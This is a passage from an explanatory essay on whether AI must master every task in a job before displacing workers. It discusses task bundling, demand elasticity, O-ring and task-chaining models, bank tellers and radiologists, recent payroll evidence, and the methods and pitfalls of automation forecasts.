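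Agents had less trouble with simple computer operations in the later trials. In February, they could hardly copy and paste an article. By the summer, they could keep rented machines running for days and send drafts to outside reviewers through a website. The trials used different models and tasks, so they don't measure how much agents improved. Still, they fit fairly well with Mollick's remark that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. The blunders in Ho's third task may be a poor guide to what goes wrong now.

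#### What a few tasks can't establish

Three failures are weak evidence about the rest of a job. If an AI system could do half of the tasks in a job, it would still fail three randomly drawn tasks about one time in eight. Ho didn't choose his tasks at random, because he wanted ones that were likely to be hard. Eleven failures would be much stronger evidence, since the same system would fail eleven randomly drawn tasks only about one time in 2,000. But Epoch AI didn't draw its tasks at random either, and it had removed one that AI could do.

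Ho was the only judge of his trial, and he had written the published article that Claude was trying to match. Another editor might have accepted Claude's draft after a third round of comments. This matters less for the website, where anyone could compare the figures with the original.

Failures also make better stories than successes. The shop at Anthropic is better known for its tungsten cubes than for the profit it later made. Hong and colleagues devote most of their summary to work that fell short and one paragraph to the chart task that Fable 5.1 had mastered, although only the chart task changed how Epoch AI's staff work. A company that gives AI a dull task and is satisfied with the result may never write about it.

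Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive, and the two biases may not cancel out. A trial is more convincing if whoever runs it publishes every result, including the AI's successes. Repeating a trial is often quick. Ho spent at most an hour on each of his three tasks, so rerunning them with a new model would take about an afternoon.

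## Must AI do every task before it costs people their jobs?

People can lose their jobs even if AI can't do every task in them. An employer can give an AI system the tasks it does well, rearrange the rest of the work and then need fewer people. This is the main objection to the per-task test. Tally 3 could not do the payroll clerk's whole job, but she might still lose it if the furniture maker gave the remaining tasks to someone in its accounts office.

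The simplest redesign is to regroup tasks. If an insurer employs ten people to handle claims and AI takes over the paperwork, the firm can have a few of them make all the phone calls. Those few then have a different job, though the AI system doesn't do every task in the old one.

A firm can also drop tasks that exist only because a person does the work. A claims handler writes notes for whoever takes over the file, fills in a time sheet and trains her holiday cover. If software processes the claims, most of these tasks become unnecessary, so the software doesn't need to be able to do them. Other tasks move to the customer. The economist James Bessen, in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), gives the example of airport kiosks, which shifted work from ticket agents to travellers. He doesn't count this as automation, because the work still takes somebody's time, but the shift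 leaves ticket agents with less work.

Some employers will accept lower quality. A hotel that pays someone to translate its menus might settle for a few odd phrases if an AI translation costs almost nothing. The per-task test can allow for this if the hotel sets the lower pass mark before testing.

A firm can lose work to AI without adopting any itself. A tax adviser's clients with simple affairs may switch to a cheap AI service that can't handle complicated returns. The adviser may then have too few clients to pay an assistant, even if the AI couldn't do half the tasks in the assistant's job description.

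### Ten people and 80% of their time

Suppose each of the insurer's ten claims handlers spends 80% of the working week on tasks AI can do, and the other 20% on calls to customers, which it can't. If the firm can pool the calls, the number of posts it needs is:

posts needed = current posts × share of time still needed from people × growth in demand

| What happens | Calculation | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
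| Demand stays the same | 10 × 0.2 × 1 | 2 |
| Demand stays the same, but checking the AI takes another 10% of the original time | 10 × 0.3 × 1 | 3 |
| Demand doubles | 10 × 0.2 × 2 | 4 |
| Demand grows fivefold | 10 × 0.2 × 5 | 10 |

Eight of the ten people lose their jobs if demand stays fixed, even though the AI fails the same essential task in every job. If demand grows to five times its original level, all ten stay and spend the whole week on the phone.

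The formula fails if the firm can't pool the remaining work. Suppose the ten people are receptionists at ten small clinics. AI could keep the records and book the appointments, which take up 80% of their time, but each clinic would still need someone at the desk all day to meet patients who arrive unannounced. All ten posts may therefore survive, though the receptionists would have more idle time. The clinics might eventually ask a nurse to greet patients instead, so whether tasks can be separated is partly the employer's choice.

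Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends both on which tasks AI can do and on how hard it is to split tasks off from the job. A page from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance lists things that can hold a job together, such as actions that need careful timing, or knowledge from one task that helps with another. Its example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is still among the best-paid medical specialties, and hiring is at a record high. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

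AI can also make a job's tasks easier to separate. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that AI could lead firms to regroup jobs without automating any task, by reducing the context lost when work passes between people. For example, if an AI summary lets any handler pick up any claim, the insurer can pool calls that it used to leave with whoever knew the file. A per-task test would not detect this change, because the AI has taken over none of the handlers' tasks.

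#### How much would demand have to grow?

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the newsletter aleximas, explains the role of demand with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the price falls and attracts enough new customers, the firm hires more workers. The dividing line is a price elasticity of 1, where sales grow in the same proportion as the price falls.

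For the ten claims handlers, this rule holds only if wages are the insurer's whole cost and the AI is free. The firm could then cut its price by 80%, and a constant elasticity of 1 would bring five times the demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, between four and five posts would remain. But if wages are only half of the cost, the price can fall by just 40%, and keeping all ten people would require an elasticity of more than 3. Even an elasticity of 1 seems optimistic in insurance, since cheaper claims processing won't cause more car accidents.

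### When one weak task spoils the rest

The calculation above treats tasks as separate blocks of time. In many jobs they are parts of one product, and a bad part can ruin it. Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993 expresses this by multiplying the quality of the tasks. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form:

value of the output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

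Here q₁ is the quality of the first task, and so on. The model has the same form as the product formula for completing a list of tasks, with qualities in place of success rates. If a lawyer's advice becomes half as good, the whole case is worth half as much, however good the research and drafting are. It also follows that improving the weak task is worth more when the others are done well.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to machines that take over some of a worker's tasks. The worker has a fixed number of hours, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. Suppose a job has five equally demanding tasks, and quality is proportional to the time spent. If a machine does one task as well as the worker did, each of the other four gets 25% more time, and the value of the output rises to 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times what it was. A machine that did its task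 only 41% as well as the worker would leave that value unchanged.

Partial automation can therefore make a worker more valuable and raise their pay. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which add up tasks as if they were independent, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) similarly contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over operators' work and sharply reduced demand for them, with a tool that only files an economist's expense claims, freeing time for research and possibly increasing demand for economists.

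The size of this benefit depends on how much extra time improves the remaining work. A consultant with an extra day might understand a client's problem much better. A payroll clerk who has already phoned an employee to confirm a change of bank details gains little by spending another hour on it, and her employer may prefer to cut her hours. The assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality simplifies the algebra but is implausible for tasks like hers.

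#### The last task is worth the most to automate

The same model suggests that jobs could disappear abruptly. In aleximas's example, automating one task costs a firm $10 million. The firm must keep paying the wage if 19 other tasks still need a person, but saves the whole wage if this is the only task left. Firms therefore have more reason to automate jobs with few tasks, and aleximas considers long-haul truck drivers at greater risk than management consultants, although consultants have higher AI exposure scores.

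A reader's comment under the article adds that workers may become more and more valuable until they suddenly lose that value. If AI fails at one of a job's 20 tasks, the job is safe from full replacement for now, but vendors and employers have the most reason to work on getting AI to do that task.

### Tasks that AI takes over because of their neighbours

A task that AI fails may also go to AI sooner than that result suggests. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for instance, defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does several consecutive steps, which the researchers call a chain, a person can check the last result instead of every step.

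Checking costs about the same however long the chain is, which can make it worthwhile to include a step that a person does better. Suppose a person needs ten minutes for a simple analysis and 15 minutes to check any AI result. The AI succeeds at the analysis 80% of the time and at the report 90% of the time, and after a failure the person has it start again. Three arrangements are possible:

- For the analysis alone, using AI takes about 19 minutes of checking on average (15 ÷ 0.8), so the person should do it by hand.
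- If the person does the analysis and AI writes the report, the two steps take about 27 minutes of the person's time (10 + 15 ÷ 0.9).
- If AI does both and the person checks only the report, they take about 21 minutes (15 ÷ 0.72).

The firm saves time by giving AI the analysis, even though a person is better at it. This assumes that the failures are independent and that the person can spot a bad analysis by reading the report. Spotting one is not always easy, as GPT-6 Astra's false discovery at Epoch AI shows. If the AI succeeded at the analysis only half the time, the chain would take 33 minutes and the person should keep doing the analysis.

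Chains also help explain why AI progress can seem to have little effect on a workplace and then change it quickly. A slightly better model may not justify reorganizing the work, but once AI is reliable enough for a longer chain, the firm may hand over several steps at once. Chains can also make AI affect two jobs differently even if it can do the same share of tasks in each. The firm needs few checks if those tasks come one after another, but it needs a check or a hand-off at each switch if they alternate with tasks for people.

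Demirer and colleagues found patterns consistent with this in data on the use of Claude. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI was used less in those where the exposed steps were scattered. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers used a language model to arrange them and checked the results against business processes that practitioners had documented. These correlations don't show that employers redesigned any jobs.

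Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks belong to which job. Broad jobs pay higher wages because they need people with many skills, while narrow jobs require more hand-offs between workers. AI could reduce both drawbacks, so Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

### Were the automated tasks the expert ones?

The tasks that remain also affect who can do the job and what it pays. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that computers changed a great deal. Both accounting clerks and inventory clerks did routine work that was easy to computerise, but their employment and pay moved in opposite directions:

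| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly pay, 1980 | Typical real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

For accounting clerks, computers mostly took over the simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping. The remaining work involved more problem-solving, so fewer people were qualified for it and pay rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, computers took over tasks that needed some expertise, such as working out prices. The remaining work was largely counting, weighing and stacking. More people could do it, so employment grew and pay fell by 13%.

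Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared old and new task lists to see which tasks had disappeared, and estimated the expertise each task required from how rare and specialised the words in its description were. This rough measure helps predict what occupations pay. Occupations that lost tasks also tended to shrink. The researchers acknowledge that computers may instead have made accounting clerks so productive that firms needed fewer of them.

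Partial automation could help or hurt the payroll clerk. If an AI system learns to interpret the union agreement and prepare tax returns, her remaining tasks might be reminding supervisors and answering the phone. The post would survive, but the firm could fill it with someone cheaper. If AI does only the data entry, she spends more time on disputes and odd cases, which should make her skills more valuable. In both cases AI can't do the whole job, so we can predict little about her pay from that alone. The effects on whole occupations are even harder to predict, and Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) presents several scenarios, from gradual automation to one in which human labour becomes obsolete.

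### What happened after earlier automation?

Bessen looked at what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. Boardinghouse keepers disappeared because people stopped wanting boardinghouses, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. Automation was extensive over those 60 years, but almost all of it took over only some of an occupation's tasks.

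Bessen's count is good evidence that machines rarely take over every task in an occupation, but weaker evidence that workers were safe. An occupation stays on the list even if most of its members lose their jobs, so the count leaves out the half million accounting clerk jobs that disappeared between 1980 and 2018. Telegraph operators also lost their jobs, whatever economists call the cause.

Rising demand sometimes saved jobs. In the 19th century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew, so output must have risen more than fiftyfold. Cloth was expensive at first, and people wanted much more of it once it became cheap, which is a hard condition for other products to meet.

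In other cases, one occupation absorbed another's work. Designers used to send page layouts to typesetters, mark corrections on the results and send them back. With the desktop publishing software of the 1980s, designers could set the pages themselves, and typesetting jobs declined while design jobs grew. In Gans's model, too, the more expert job can survive while the job below it disappears. Typesetters lost jobs even though a per-task test would have shown that the software could not set a page without a person.

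#### Bank tellers after the cash machine

People who think automation fears are exaggerated often cite bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of tellers' cash handling, but according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly. Branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened more. Bessen calculated in 2016 that full-time equivalent teller jobs had grown by 2% a year since 2000. The Argument notes that tellers also spent less time counting bills and more time selling bank services.

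The Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects the number of US tellers to fall by 13%, or 44,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, cites a 15% drop between 2022 and 2023 alone, and links branch closures to services such as depositing checks by phone. The Richmond Fed reports that closures spiked after mobile and online banking became common, because many customers no longer needed a bank nearby.

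A banking app can't count a bag of coins or calm an angry customer at the counter, so it would fail a test against the teller's job description. But it still reduced the need for tellers by giving customers less reason to visit the branch. The cash machine did more of a teller's tasks, yet for decades it seems to have led to fewer job losses.

### Has AI already reduced employment?

The best recent data come from payrolls. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 US firms, which had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. From then until April 2026, employment grew a little more slowly in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI (1.1% a year) than in the least exposed fifth (2.0% a year).

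The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations is much larger for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over the whole period, it fell by about 12% in the former and rose by about 7% in the latter. Young software developers and customer service workers were among the groups whose employment fell.

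The kind of AI use also seems to matter. The Lab combined its payroll data with records of how people use Claude. Young workers did worse in occupations where a larger share of use was automation, with people handing over whole tasks. The share of use in which people collaborated with Claude had no clear relationship with employment. This fits the idea that delegating tasks to AI can eliminate jobs before AI can do a whole job. But the usage data come from one company's product and don't show what employers decided.

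Researchers still disagree about what caused the decline in junior hiring. One study in the Lab's summary of other work found that junior employment fell at US firms that adopted AI. A Danish study found similar age patterns, but they were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another found that exposure to remote work could explain the decline, and several found no effect on total employment. The Lab's own sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it misses jobs that moved to new companies.

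Gan's task scores separate producing a first version (execution) from judging it (evaluation). If AI makes execution less expensive but firms still want a person to judge the results, jobs that consist mostly of execution should shrink more. Between 2022 and 2025, white-collar occupations whose execution share was ten percentage points higher did grow more slowly, by about 1.4 percentage points a year.

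But the gap was just as large between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and Gan found it in every period since 2012. The gap is also mainly between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management, and mostly disappears in comparisons within a group. Something other than generative AI must have caused much of it. His test found no separate effect on young workers, but it used data on people already in the labour force and could not detect firms that had stopped hiring. It therefore doesn't contradict the Stanford figures.

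Gan also suggests a slower effect that nobody can measure yet. Junior staff learn to recognise a bad report partly by writing reports and having them corrected. If firms give this work to AI and hire fewer juniors, they may run short of experienced people to check the AI, but not until the juniors they didn't hire would have become senior.

### What can the test refute?

The per-task test can show that a particular system cannot fill a particular post. If the furniture maker dismissed its payroll clerk and left everything to Tally 3, nobody would stop a thief from redirecting an employee's wages. An employer who knows this before dismissing anyone can avoid having to back down as the Commonwealth Bank did.

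The test can't show that the clerk's job is safe. She would need to know how many hours she spends on the tasks that Tally 3 fails, who else could do them, and whether the firm is growing. If those tasks take six hours a week and the office manager has time to spare, the firm may not need a payroll clerk. Or it might hire an outside payroll company that uses AI and employs one clerk for every 20 clients. Her job is more secure if the tasks come up throughout the day and depend on knowing the staff.

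Job losses don't prove that an AI system can do every task in a job. Suppose the insurer cuts eight of its ten claims handlers because AI now does 80% of the work of each job, and the two who remain make the calls that all ten used to make. A headline may say that AI has replaced eight people, but a director who took it literally and dismissed the other two would have nobody left to speak to customers.

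## How does the task-by-task test change automation forecasts?

A per-task test describes one system on one date, but people also want to know what later systems will be able to do. Forecasts based on the tasks in a job can be very different from forecasts based on the whole occupation. Two well-known estimates of the share of jobs at high risk from automation, 47% and 9%, differ mainly for this reason.

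Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the higher figure, for the US, in 2013. According to Epoch AI's review of automation forecasts, they asked AI researchers whether technology could soon take over each of 70 occupations completely. They then related the answers to nine O*NET ratings in areas where computers were weak: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. This gave them a score for every other occupation, and they counted anything above 70% as high risk.

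In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn started from the same scores but added a survey in which workers reported their tasks. They estimated how the risk varied with those tasks, then calculated a score for each worker. They found that only 9% of jobs across OECD countries were at high risk.

Suppose there are 1,000 bookkeepers and the occupation has an automation risk score of 80%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 1,000 as high risk. If 900 of them also advise clients or train colleagues, and these tasks lower their scores to 60%, below the high-risk cutoff, the task-based method counts only the other 100, even with the same assumptions about what computers can do.

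The 70% threshold exaggerates the difference, because a worker whose score falls from 75% to 65% drops out of the count although the risk has hardly changed. The 9% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 91% of jobs were safe. Arntz and her colleagues also inferred whether a computer could do each task from the researchers' opinions about whole occupations, rather than asking about each task directly. But a 2019 study that did ask 156 experts about tasks also found few occupations entirely exposed to automation.

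Both figures are now out of date. Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Erdil (2025) points out in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that deep learning overturned this assumption. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that creative skill may no longer be much of an obstacle to automation, given how well AI now produces text and images. The 9% estimate has the same weakness because it uses the same scores.

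### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Looking at tasks made automation seem less of a threat in this case, but in a series of surveys of AI researchers, asking about tasks made it seem much closer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey, which had two versions of a question about AI overtaking people at all work.

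Respondents to one version estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents to the other estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do them without human help and "better and more cheaply than human workers". In both versions, respondents were told to consider what was feasible, not what firms would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

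Averaging the researchers' probabilities gave these dates for a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in every occupation. Even if a job is more than its tasks, it is hard to see why automating the rest would take another 69 years.

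Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. They may have included the time firms take to adopt AI, despite instructions not to. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

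The later date is better informed if thinking about surgeons reminded people of tasks they had overlooked, but if they were thinking about adoption, they were answering a different question. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last, respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics, the group closest to their own work. They may have overrated their own jobs, or may have known more about the difficult parts.

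The broad dates also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers asked for the year when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, but the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. These larger shifts evidently reflect changed views about much more than the 32 tasks.

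AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey round in 2024, with results forthcoming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still treats the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a different survey from spring 2026, defines AGI more precisely. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050.

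This definition specifies a standard, a cost and a share of tasks, so it is much easier to check than "human-level AI". But a system that always fails the same two of a job's 20 tasks would meet the 90% requirement. Even if the forecast is right, every office job could still have a task that needs a person in 2050.

### Reading scans and being a radiologist

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists is an example of a prediction about one task becoming a prediction about a job. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 Hinton clarified that he had been speaking only about analysing images.

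The ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10%. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, and there were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, also reports a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists carry out the scans, a different job from the one Hinton was talking about.

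Besides interpreting images, radiologists supervise examinations, decide how to scan a patient, explain results to other doctors and teach. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 that found radiologists there spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. However, Watts's account of a newer study puts the figure at about 67%. A reader commenting on Mousa's article suggests that the figures differ partly because many radiologists now work remotely and hardly deal with patients.

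If AI took over all image reading and hospitals could pool the remaining work, they would need 64 of every 100 radiologists on the lower figure but only 33 on the higher one. To keep all 100 busy, demand would have to rise by 56% in the first case and triple in the second. Faster scans can increase demand considerably. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

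So far, AI hasn't taken over even the task of reading scans. Mousa explains that most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to get through a day. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. One model mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Hinton therefore seems to have been too early about the task as well as the job, because "reading scans" is a large collection of tasks.

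Payment rules and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses made by software alone. Radiologists' employment could therefore keep growing even if AI read every scan better than they do. The case is good evidence against treating one task as the whole job, but weak evidence about what AI can do.

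Newer forecasts divide the job into tasks. Morton's *What effect will AI have on the radiologist workforce?* describes a Stanford study whose researchers expect AI to reduce radiologists' working hours by up to 49% in five years, mainly by drafting reports and taking over some X-rays and mammograms. They still consider job losses unlikely because the number of scans keeps growing.

That conclusion needs a separate forecast of demand. If the 49% is based on a fixed number of scans, scans would have to almost double in five years to keep total hours the same. At the pace of 2000 to 2008, they would rise by only about a third. The current shortage of radiologists could make up some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

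### From one task to twenty in 2030

Going from one task to a whole job also changes what the projection by Mertens and colleagues means for 2030. If a job has 20 written tasks like theirs and failures are independent, the projected success rates give these chances of passing all 20:

| Pass mark | One task | 20 tasks in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 88–97% | 8–54% |
| As good as an average worker's | 85–96% | 4–44% |
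| Better than an average worker's | 78–91% | 0.7–15% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that failures are independent and that every task in the job has the same success rate, although the projected range reflects tasks of different lengths. Depending on how failures are distributed, the chance of passing all 20 tasks could be anywhere from zero to 88% if the average success rate is 88%, and from 40% to 97% if the average is 97%.

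The tasks are also easier than a real job in some ways, since each comes with all the information needed to do it, and harder in others, since the system gets no chance to correct its mistakes. Mertens and colleagues consider their projection an upper bound.

The calculation still illustrates how far apart the dates for a task and for a whole job can be. If the odds of success kept growing by 50% a year, models would need roughly four and a half to eight years after 2030 to reach 99.5% per task, the rate needed for a 90% chance of passing all 20. Mertens and colleagues similarly suggest that near-perfect results at the level of an average worker might come by 2035, but they warn that estimates for very high success rates depend especially heavily on the shape of the curve they chose.

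### Extending a single trend

Another common method is to extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Less than three weeks earlier, the best result had been 1.5 hours. Experts surveyed at about that time expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and later models may well have passed that.

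According to Epoch AI, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, extended the time-horizon trend to predict when AI would become a "superhuman coder", and then had such systems automate AI research. If the horizon doubles every six months, it will grow from three hours in May 2026 to a working day in early 2027 and a 40-hour week in early 2028. Experts in the 2026 survey were more cautious and gave a median date of 2030 for a working-day horizon, while forecasters with strong track records gave 2028.

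A 40-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a week of somebody's job. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small language model with coordinating five research projects that involve a million lines of code and have no clear criterion for success. A week of office work also includes many different short tasks, and AI may be much worse at some of them than at programming.

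For example, Ho notes in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than when it is programming. Both horizons grow at about the same pace, roughly two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings, so screen-based work would reach any given horizon about three years after programming. If a job needs both, a forecast based only on the programming trend would be about three years too early.

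Ho objects more generally to forecasts that treat job X as "just doing Y" and predict when AI will be able to do Y. He thinks their dates are too early because it is often hard to know what else limits a job until AI has taken over the obvious parts. He expects AI to do large parts of his own work between 2027 and 2029, but to need several more years to do all of it.

Unknown tasks make forecasts too early because AI can't do a whole job until it can do every essential task. Suppose a forecaster has listed 15 of a job's 20 essential tasks and predicted the right date for each. If every task is equally likely to be the last one AI becomes able to do, there is a 25% chance that the last task is missing from the list and the forecast for the job is too early. The real chance may be higher, because unwritten duties seem to be harder for AI agents than written ones.

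### Why present failures can mislead

Erdil takes the opposing view, arguing that forecasters repeatedly imagine future AI as a better version of current AI and so miss abilities that current systems lack altogether. In the 2010s, economists began describing AI as a cheap way to make predictions, because the leading systems mostly did that. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

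A per-task test in 2016 would have correctly recorded failures on nearly all such work, but a forecast for 2026 based on those results would have been badly wrong. The results would also have shown no trend to extrapolate, because constant scores of zero don't show when a system will start to succeed.

Erdil's main example is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of US work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile. AI would then reduce costs by about 15% on the resulting 4.6% of work. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models, but he objects to the assumption that AI will be able to do roughly the same tasks in ten years as it can now. He expects most of the gains to come from tasks it can't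 yet do.

For tasks like these, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which shows that a learning system can do them with limited computing power and experience. He estimates that AI developers already have enough of both for most tasks but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations. That upper limit is 15 to 19 powers of ten above the total developers had used by 2025, which was between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰.

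If each tenfold increase in computing is equally likely to bring the discovery, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives it about a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he thinks the true figure is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, for which there is little evidence. The calculation gives a reason not to rule out sudden progress, but it is less useful for predicting dates.

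General progress can also enable AI to do many more tasks at once. If Tally 3 misses wrong time sheets and suspicious changes of bank details for the same reason, such as not noticing when something is unusual, one improvement could fix both. Suppose AI can't yet do three of the tasks in a job, and each has a 70% chance of being automatable by 2029. The chance that AI can do all three by then is 34% if the tasks are independent, but 70% if they all depend on the same advance. A forecaster who multiplies the separate chances could therefore predict full automation much too late.

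AI may also do the work in a way that makes some listed tasks unnecessary. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk for its own list of AI research tasks. At the furniture maker, a system that recorded everyone's hours automatically might never need to remind a supervisor to approve a time sheet. AI's progress at sending reminders would then be a poor basis for forecasting when it could do the job.

Erdil and Ho disagree less than they seem to. Ho also expects AI to do his whole job eventually, and Erdil accepts that extending a trend often works well for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. A per-task test is therefore more useful for forecasting progress on those tasks than on tasks a system can't yet do at all. Tally 3 found discrepancies in 19 of 30 time sheets, so testing later versions could show how fast it is improving. It stopped none of the 30 suspicious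 changes of bank details, and we can infer very little from that about what a system will do in 2029.

Automation forecasts have erred in both directions, so past mistakes don't justify moving every date the same way. Frey and Osborne underestimated AI when they thought creative work would be hard to automate, while Hinton expected too much too soon. The error depends on which tasks the forecaster has overlooked and what a new kind of system turns out to be good at.

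### What should a forecast state?

To account for both arguments, a forecaster would specify a job, its essential results, the pass mark and required success rate for each result, a maximum cost and a date. The forecaster would then estimate the chance that AI can do all the listed tasks by that date, without treating the tasks as independent, because the same advances may make several of them possible. The forecaster would also allow for tasks that nobody has listed, and separately predict what the employer is likely to do.

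For the furniture maker, such a forecast might look like this, with invented figures:

| By the end of 2029 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A system on sale can do every listed essential task | 60% |
| If so, no unlisted essential task still needs a person | 75% |
| A system can do the payroll clerk's whole job | 45% |
| The firm no longer employs a payroll clerk | 50% |

The 45% comes from multiplying the first two figures. The chance that the post disappears can be higher than that, because the firm might give the remaining tasks to somebody else, or lower, if the firm prefers to keep a person responsible for wages.

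New evidence would change different parts of the forecast. If a trial reveals a duty that nobody had written down, the 75% should fall. If a new model passes several tasks that no earlier model passed, the 60% should rise, perhaps by a lot. If the firm finds a way to do without time sheets, it should remove that task from the list and explain why. At the end of 2029, the firm could check the forecast by testing the systems on sale and looking at its payroll. Frey and Osborne gave no date for their 47%, so no one could check it this way.
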